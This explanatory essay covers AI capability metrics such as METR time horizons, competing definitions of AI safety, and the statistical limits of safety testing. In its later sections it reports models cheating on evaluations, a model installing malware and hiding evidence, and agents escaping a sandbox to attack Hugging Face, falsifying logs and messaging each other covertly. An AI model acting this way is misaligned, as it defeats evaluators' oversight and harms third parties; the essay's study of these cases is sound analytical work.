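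An index also depends on how its questions are divided into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. Some conclusions stay the same under a different index, however. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used the ECI to measure how outdated the tested models were. When it switched to another index, which covered 55 per cent of the papers, two of its results kept the same direction.

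### Hours as a unit

METR tried to avoid an arbitrary scale by measuring capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
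2. It runs the AI model on each task six times, usually with software that checks the result.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the same S-shape as the one in item response theory, but the difficulty of a task comes from how long people take to do it rather than from the models' scores. Hours have a true zero, so one horizon can be twice another, but it doesn't follow that the model with the longer horizon is twice as capable.

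A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows it.

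The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different. METR (2026) reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

Within software, estimates of time horizons depend on details of the method. When METR changed its pool of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, according to METR (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In a later check, METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons for 50 per cent success by up to 35 per cent and raise those for 80 per cent success by up to 100 per cent.

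The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. This is an informal reanalysis on a forum, and AI wrote nearly all of its code. The pattern still makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

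A larger problem appeared in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal details of the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
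|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating attempts as failures suits someone who wants to know how often the model will do a task within the rules. As a measure of capability, the result may be too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes treats finding a hole in the test as skill at the task. Discarding them left METR with no data on several long tasks, which are the most useful for estimating a long horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other figures would put it far ahead.

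METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. So in this case the natural unit was less informative than the ordinary benchmarks it was meant to improve on.

In November 2026, METR published an update to the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The results were much weaker on work that needs judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful,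 and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Prediction without a theory

Even granting most of this, a defender of these indices can argue that using them doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A number that predicts how well a model will do on new tasks is useful to someone choosing a model, whatever the number measures. Cronbach and Meehl accepted similar reasoning for a tester who wants only to predict students' sweating palms. Some uses need even less. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks quality-adjusted prices for AI services, which requires one capability number for each model. It estimates that number with item response methods, and the scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the resulting price index.

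The evidence that the ECI predicts other things is encouraging but narrow. Ho and colleagues report that, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their capability scores explain an average of 71 per cent of the variance in results. Those results helped to produce the capability scores, so this figure mostly shows how well the formula fits the data, rather than how well it predicts. A better test used about 60 per cent of the models METR had measured to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked that relationship on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 62 per cent for the typical single benchmark. But the time horizon is also based on automatically checked tests, and newer models do better on almost everything, so the two measures would agree to some extent anyway.

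Predicting success at real work is a harder test of the time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The time horizon correctly predicts that longer tasks are harder and that success rises on both, but it is much worse at predicting the success rate itself. Agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while on METR's tasks the best models had reached a time horizon of about a working week.

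The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated the human times and some of the agents may not have used its newest model. The kind of work also made a large difference, with agents succeeding in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models. A firm that knows only how many hours its tasks take therefore can't use METR's chart to predict its success rate.

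Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such charts and real work is widening. He says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks whose success can be checked mechanically, while real work is messier. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast when AI will do months of research unaided, but a weaker objection to using the index to choose between two models, because scores can exaggerate every model's ability and still rank the models correctly.

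A tidy factor structure can't replace checks of this kind. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests of validity give conflicting results for economic benchmarks of leading AI models. A prediction that held for past models can also stop holding. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the ECI, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do so more aggressively. Users of an index who don't know why high scores go with good work can't tell whether that kind of training would break the connection, so they have to keep comparing the index's predictions with how each new generation of models performs.

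## What people mean by AI safety

Long before anyone applied the word "safety" to AI, engineers used it to mean that the risk a system poses is acceptable. People who work on AI use the word in that sense, but also for preventing human extinction, getting machines to do what people intend, and keeping prejudice out of hiring. Two companies could each truthfully report that their new model is safer than the last, even if neither model is safer by the other company's definition.

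### The engineering definition

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) quote this definition in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Fearnley and Habli (2025) give a similar one in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, and note that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, uses the same idea. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a system can be safe even if it occasionally hurts someone. Engineers traditionally consider harms to human health, property and the environment.

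Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in a chemical plant about once a year, and the authorities will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The emergency valve may fail no more than once in 5,000 uses, or 0.02 per cent of the time. Engineers sort such requirements into four safety integrity levels. This one falls in level 3, which covers failure rates from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, while level 1 allows up to 10 per cent. The plant becomes safe when the valve meets the requirement. Reducing the valve's failure rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would still leave the plant unsafe.

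A safety verdict applies only to a particular use in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this to aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

### Five conceptions

"AI safety" can mean a property of a system or a field of research, and progress in one isn't always progress in the other. A pocket calculator is safe although no safety researcher has worked on it. A research project can belong to the field even if it makes no system safer. The table lists five conceptions of AI safety that people apply to systems, to the field, or to both.

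| Conception | Main concern | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Injury, damage and pollution in a stated use | Risk falls below a limit set in advance |
| Prevention of any harm | All of these, plus bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and economic harm | Less harm of any kind |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Human extinction, loss of control over future systems, mass deaths | A lower chance of catastrophe, even if everyday harms continue |
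| Alignment | Systems that pursue something other than what people intend or value | A closer match between the two |
| Security | Attackers who steal, manipulate or exploit a system | Attacks that used to work now fail |

Alignment covers both doing what the user intends and respecting the values of people in general, and these aims can conflict. An assistant that helps a fraudster is aligned with his intentions, but not with the values of most other people. A developer who reports better alignment therefore has to say whether the model follows instructions more closely or is better at refusing bad ones.

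Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose reserving "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for defence against deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental corruption. But an attacker who alters the message can also replace the checksum with one that matches, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a driverless car may cope well with ordinary traffic and still be easy to hack.

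The boundary between safety and security is less clear when harm involves both. If a hacker crashes the car, a security failure has caused a safety failure. Lin and colleagues also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes preventing malicious use in "safety", though they would call much of that security. They put alignment, bias and the risk of extinction under safety, so their division by intent doesn't determine which unintended harms matter.

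### Three hard cases

A model that refuses every request, a weapon that hits only its intended targets, and a hiring tool that never malfunctions but favours men would each count as safe under some definitions but not others. These conclusions follow from the definitions, though few people who use the definitions have discussed these cases.

| Conception | Model that refuses everything | Reliable weapon | Biased hiring tool |
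|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Safe, unless someone depends on its help | Can be safe for operators and bystanders | Safe in the traditional sense |
| Prevention of any harm | Safe, unless withholding help is a harm | Unsafe for its targets | Unsafe |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Safe | Safe, unless an army uses it on a vast scale | Outside the scope |
| Alignment | Fails, unless people wanted refusals | Aligned with its commander | Depends on what the employer wanted |
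| Security | Hard to misuse, though thieves might copy it and remove the refusals | Secure if the enemy can't take control of it | Secure if nobody can tamper with it |

A model that refuses every request would achieve a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. But Fearnley and Habli say that a system's safety depends partly on whether it can do what it is meant to do. The model's refusals would hurt nobody if its job were to write jokes, but they could kill people if a hospital used it to answer calls about poisoning.

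The engineering definition is hard to apply to the weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West write that safety-critical risks concern harm that arises while a system is trying to meet its purpose, "and not the intent itself". On that view, the weapon is working properly when it kills its target. But they also say that safety means preventing hazards that come from the purpose itself, which would make the weapon unsafe by design. They seem to prefer the first view for military systems, since they ask for testing that prevents casualties while maximising the destruction of intended adversaries within international humanitarian law.

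Under the broad conception, the weapon is plainly harmful, but research that helps it spare bystanders still counts as safety research because it reduces harm. The conception defines a field by the aims of its projects, and a project can aim to reduce the harm from a system that remains dangerous.

Suppose the hiring tool learned from a firm's past decisions and now reproduces them exactly. It is aligned with the firm's intentions if the firm wanted to copy those decisions, but not if it wanted the best candidates. Fearnley and Habli treat biased hiring as an example of "safety" widening beyond its engineering meaning. But they quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which lists discriminatory hiring algorithms among accidents caused by system failures or unexpected behaviour. Whether the tool has failed depends on whether fairness was among its requirements.

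### The argument for including every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad conception of the field, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. Many researchers would say they agree. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, people often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and catastrophe from future systems as the real subject.

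Their method is conceptual engineering, which means asking what concept it would be best to have, given what people need it for. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what the field's typical projects have in common, and should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. Typical projects range from philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power to software that detects unusual inputs. What they share is the aim of preventing or reducing harm.
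3. A narrower concept would exclude some of these projects, and a broader one would add projects that don't share this aim.
4. The way people draw the field's boundary affects which research gets priority and which experts politicians consult.
5. A community that chooses projects and experts only by how much they can reduce harm will reduce it more than one that first restricts the kind of harm or the method.
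6. The broad conception therefore serves both purposes best.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers who study bias should publish in the same places as those who study catastrophe. They argue that these risks often have a common source. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text.

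They also say that their concept of AI safety doesn't include everything good. Research on whether the people who use AI have legitimate power, on justice for people AI has already harmed, or on new forms of political representation can fall outside AI safety, because the research's main aim may not be to reduce harm.

Someone who thinks the field is about catastrophe can challenge step 3. Most technical safety research uses existing models, but it could still belong to a field concerned with future catastrophe if its lessons carry over to future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that two teams might then run similar experiments, and only the team that framed its results in terms of future systems would count as doing safety research, which they consider a form of gatekeeping. Their complaint about labeling is fair, but it doesn't show that the two teams' work is equally useful for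 preventing catastrophe.

A more serious worry is that a broad field would pay less attention to extreme risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophe would still get priority if it deserved to, but no longer automatically. They suspect it wouldn't deserve priority over other work.

This answer relies on step 5, which is nearly self-evident if the community judges projects correctly, because removing a restriction can't make the best available choice worse. But real communities make mistakes, and these may favour work on existing harms, which have victims and data, over work on a catastrophe that has never happened. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to do and to assess on systems that exist. Funders who prefer results they can check might therefore neglect extreme risks even if they wanted to reduce harm as much as possible.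 A separate field devoted to catastrophe could correct for that bias, but so could a reserved budget within a broad field. The worry is therefore a good reason to protect some research on extreme risks, but a weaker reason to restrict the word "safety" to it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini question whether AI safety should be defined as a branch of safety engineering, though engineers can object that "safety" already has a settled meaning. They argue that this definition adds to their own conception only if it requires engineering methods. It would then exclude philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license powerful models.

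That reply works against a rule about methods, but the engineers' definition of a safe system is a separate matter. Suppose a project reduces the deaths caused by a system from 100 a year to 90, and the tolerable number is 10. The project is a success for AI safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field, but an engineer can still correctly call the system unsafe. A company therefore creates confusion when it cites its safety research as evidence that its product is safe.

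### How the word widened

Fearnley and Habli describe the change in the meaning of "safety" as concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. For example, in the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. It later expanded horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning adults at work or intimidating people online, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unintentional act.

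"Safety" has expanded horizontally in AI, they argue, to include systemic injustice and existential risk. Their examples are propaganda that undermines trust in democratic institutions, biased decisions about jobs, loans and criminal justice, and a superintelligent system that seizes control of infrastructure or weapons. The term has also expanded vertically to include milder harms to mental health. Engineers already counted trauma and other severe psychological injury, but researchers now also count the anxiety that manipulative chatbots can cause and the effects of social media feeds that encourage compulsive use and constant comparison with others. Some have proposed that safety benchmarks cover offensive language for similar reasons.

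Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. Nuclear plants were largely closed systems with well-understood ways of failing, so engineers could list most of what might go wrong. A chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything can cause kinds of harm that a reactor can't.

They identify benefits and costs of the expansion without saying whether it is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who manage risk consider more of the ways AI can hurt someone, including how different harms interact and where reducing one increases another. Another expected benefit is better safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. When "safety" could mean many things, a developer has to specify which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This benefit is more a hope than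 an observed result, since most published safety cases still concern physical harm.

Because "safety" is a vague word, people disagree about what the field is for. After the international AI Safety Summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Both feared that the field would take on too much and that its name would lose any definite meaning. Other researchers dislike the inclusion of existential risk, partly because they don't want to be associated with the philosophical movements that emphasize that risk. The vagueness also makes it easier to present an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety, a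 practice called safetywashing.

Fearnley and Habli measure expansion from the engineering definition, but the research community that called its subject "AI safety" started from a different concern. According to Lin and colleagues, discussion of AI safety from the mid-2000s was largely about keeping hypothetical superintelligent systems beneficial and under control. For that community, AI safety originally meant existential risk, and bias was added later. Existential risk partly fits even the engineering definition, because extinction is an extreme harm to human health. The concern that humanity might survive but lose its power to shape its own future goes beyond that definition.

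Khlaaf and Myers West make the harsher charge of "safety revisionism". They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the engineering sense of safety with measures of alignment and capability, while keeping the vocabulary that gives engineers' claims their authority. Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models, for instance, uses safety cases to help set targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets an existing target. Companies also claim that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or saying what probability of one would be tolerable.

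Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military officials will hear familiar terms and approve systems that have only "a veneer of safety". They also think the new usage has damaged the reputation of the word "safety". The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would be won by building reliable power plants and factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

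The charge is convincing for technical terms such as "safety case", especially when a company is selling to an army that already uses the term in its strict sense. It is less convincing for the word "safety", which had an ordinary meaning before engineers gave it a technical one. Researchers who worried about superintelligence in the 2000s were using that ordinary meaning and had no military standard to evade.

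There are also good reasons to define safety more widely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to an autonomous system that might act against people. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess it against, and there are no past failures from which to calculate the chance of an unprecedented one. Khlaaf and Myers West would say that such a model should not go into a weapon or a power station until someone has assessed it for that use. That is sensible in those cases, but it doesn't help to assess a model that millions of people already use for purposes its maker never specified.

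### What the renamed institutes test

In 2025 both the British and the American governments removed "Safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute in 2023, had said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and ministers said in the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images.

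Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other government programmes would deal with bias, and that the country could not ignore risks that come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address the harms the institute had dropped.

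The institute's tests since then support part of each account. In 2026 its staff were trying to get chatbots to explain how to make anthrax and to give hacking advice, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute also still studies what models do unprompted. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos, without specific instructions, tried to install malicious software, invented false identities and hid the evidence. Lin and colleagues would class much of that as a safety problem, because the harmful behaviour came from the model rather than an attacker. The institute's remit therefore describes its work more exactly than its new name does. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and justified its AI plans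 by citing cyber, biological and emerging AI threats, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

The American institute changed more. In 2024 its remit included risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tasked it with testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its other tasks were to compare American AI with adversaries' AI, look for foreign influence, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

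That September, the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted to distract them from their task. The centre also measured price, popularity and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Price and popularity are not measures of safety under any of the five conceptions.

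The name alone didn't cause these changes, since each government changed the remit at the same time, and the American comparison was part of a presidential plan. Even so, the wording indicates which tests officials thought worth funding. The biased hiring tool was clearly within the British institute's original remit, and neither body now has much reason to examine it. The American body has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its subject as commercial "SI systems", while the earlier statement used "AI systems".

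### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Every conception of AI safety requires someone to decide what counts as harm. The decision is less obvious in alignment and security, but someone still has to choose whose values a system should follow and which of its assets deserve protection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety researchers mostly assume that the outcome they are trying to prevent is harmful and that they can measure it. A test can count how many women a hiring tool rejects, but judging whether the tool wronged them requires a view of fairness.

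Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr suggested capping the risk from nuclear power at the level people accept in daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that society has made no such decision about AI, so developers in effect make it themselves.

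Even people who agree on what is harmful have to weigh harms against one another. If one person is disabled for a year, or 365 people are disabled for a day each, the same number of days is lost, but the single long disability is worse on what Starr called an individual scale of values. Similarly, a system that kills one person every year has the same expected number of deaths as a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people. Someone who especially fears mass deaths will want to fix the second system first.

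People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about everyday harm disagree partly about how to weigh a small chance of disaster against frequent, smaller harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to rank projects by how much harm they prevent, but no such ranking exists until someone has chosen that weighting.

Some people propose to avoid the choice by counting an AI system as safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than the average person. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. A thousand doctors who each misdiagnose one patient in a hundred will mostly make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them. One program with the same error rate, installed in a thousand hospitals, could misdiagnose the same disease in all of them.

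## Why tests of a model do not settle whether it is safe

Once someone has decided how much harm is acceptable, a tester still has to show that a model stays within that limit. This is harder than showing that the model can do something. To show that a model can prove a certain theorem, a tester needs only one correct proof that the model didn't copy. But a tester who claims that a model is safe has to show that unacceptable harm won't occur in any of the conditions in which people will use it.

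One successful proof shows that a model can prove a theorem. Failed attempts, however many, don't show that it can't, because better instructions or tools might still produce a success. The claim that a model never gives dangerous advice covers every answer the model could give, so a single dangerous answer refutes it and no finite number of good answers proves it.

This contrast is a little less sharp in practice. "Can" often means "can do reliably", and engineers tolerate some risk, so they need to know only that the rate of harm stays below a limit under all the expected conditions. That claim is weaker than "no harm ever", but a tester still has to infer it from a sample.

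How hard a claim is to settle by testing depends on its form, whether or not it contains the word "safe". "This model can help someone build a weapon" is an existence claim, which one example can prove, so testing is a good way to find dangers. "This model can't help anyone build a weapon" is a universal claim, even though it is about capability. A developer who calls a model safe because it is too weak to do harm therefore also has to defend a universal claim.

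### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

When a model passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than that bound, *n* tests would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* attributes the rule to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and warns surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient has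 yet come to harm.

If people use the model a million times a day, a bound of 3 in 1,000 allows up to 3,000 failures a day. The table shows how often models with different failure rates would pass the developer's test.

| True failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses | Chance of no failures in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90% |
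| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% |

The test would usually catch the worst of these models, but it would hardly distinguish a model that fails once a day from one that fails 100 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. Even the emergency valve in the chemical plant, which may fail once in 5,000 uses, would need about 15,000 tests without a failure.

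The figure of 3,000 failures a day is an upper bound, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such bounds can backfire when people reuse them in predictions and decisions. They recommend starting from everything already known about the likely rate. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary starting assumption. A developer who initially treated every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would expect a rate of about 1 in 1,000 after the tests found no failures. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that rate.

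### What the calculation assumes

O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, lists the conditions for the rule of three: the trials must be independent, each must have only two possible outcomes, and the probability of failure must be constant. Tests of AI models can break all three.

If the 1,000 prompts are 100 rewordings each of ten questions, and the model treats every rewording of a question alike, the developer has run only ten independent tests. The upper bound is then 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

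Sorting answers into harmful and harmless requires a scorer who can recognise harm. If the scorer misses half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000. Some harms are hard to recognise even in real use. Deepak P. (2024) points out in *AI Safety* that if a biased hiring system gives no reasons for its decisions, a rejected applicant may be unable to show that it harmed her, and the system can go on passing as safe.

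A model fails as often in use as it did in testing only if the tests resemble real use, and attackers deliberately look for inputs that the tests missed. Suppose one wording in a million gets round a model's safeguards. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate then rises as more people copy it, even though the model hasn't changed.

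A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might recognise nine tests out of ten and always behave well in those, but fail 2 per cent of the time when it treats the situation as real. In 1,000 tests it would fail about twice, a rate of 0.2 per cent, while its users would see failures ten times as often. Running a million tests would give a more precise figure but would not close this gap, because the model would still recognise nine out of ten of them.

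### Models that know someone is scoring them

An incident in July 2026 provided detailed evidence that models can reason about the tests they are taking. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) try to break into software through a specified flaw. Some agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

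OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents had read the benchmark's paper and code online, and that their written reasoning was often about how to satisfy the scorer. Most had already obtained their task's answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to reject an answer they hadn't reached through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. In many cases the agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer, which did nothing to improve their scores.

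METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. On either account, the agents knew that they were taking a test, partly because their instructions described the rules for passing. This doesn't show that they would have recognised a test that looked like ordinary work. It also doesn't show that models behave better when they recognise a test, since thinking about the scorer seems to have made these agents behave worse.

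The incident is still a problem for testers, because some agents also interfered with the evidence. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in roughly 7 per cent. All the cases it found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The runs also weren't independent. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

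METR's findings are also limited. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

Even perfect tests of a model can't settle whether it is safe if safety isn't a property of the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it mostly isn't. One of their examples is an email that tells someone about an urgent project deadline and asks them to open an attachment. A manager's request for this email is harmless, but a fraudster could use the same email for phishing, which means tricking people into opening something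 malicious. The text can be identical in both cases because the harm comes from the attachment. The model never sees the attachment, so it could refuse to write every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

The same problem arises with disinformation. Even if a model never stated a falsehood, someone could present its accurate summaries of news stories in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model. Developers can also monitor accounts, since hundreds of requests from one user reveal more about that user's purpose than a single request.

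Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whoever asks for it. They first made an exception for sexual images of people who haven't consented too, but withdrew it because a model can't detect whether someone has consented. They still think it is reasonable for developers to make models refuse all nude images, since users lose much less than they would if models refused all emails. A rule inside the model can therefore work without the missing context if people can tolerate its mistakes.

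The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues more broadly in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that only its uses can be safe or unsafe. But he accepts that an aeroplane is unsafe if it is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The comparison with a laptop fails if a model can cause serious harm that none of its users wanted.

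One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. That claim is about where to intervene, but there is also a case that some dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way under a range of conditions, belong to the model. A tendency to deceive users is a plausible example. The argument about phishing depends on information that the model lacks. But a model doesn't need information about who the user is to avoid saying it has checked a calculation when it hasn't, because that statement is about its own work.

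A tester could compare two models by giving them the same tasks, tools and instructions and counting how often each misreports what it has done. If one misreports more often in every set-up the tester tries, it is reasonable to call that model more deceptive. If the ranking changes between set-ups, the tester has to say which set-up the comparison is for. Deceiving less often is an improvement, but it doesn't make a model safe for every use, because a model that never deceives anyone can still get the dose of a medicine wrong.

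### The model, the containment and the task

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was more like an accident than misuse. But the model's dispositions explain only part of it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations of such incidents should establish which models were involved, what conditions they were operating under, and which safeguards were active.

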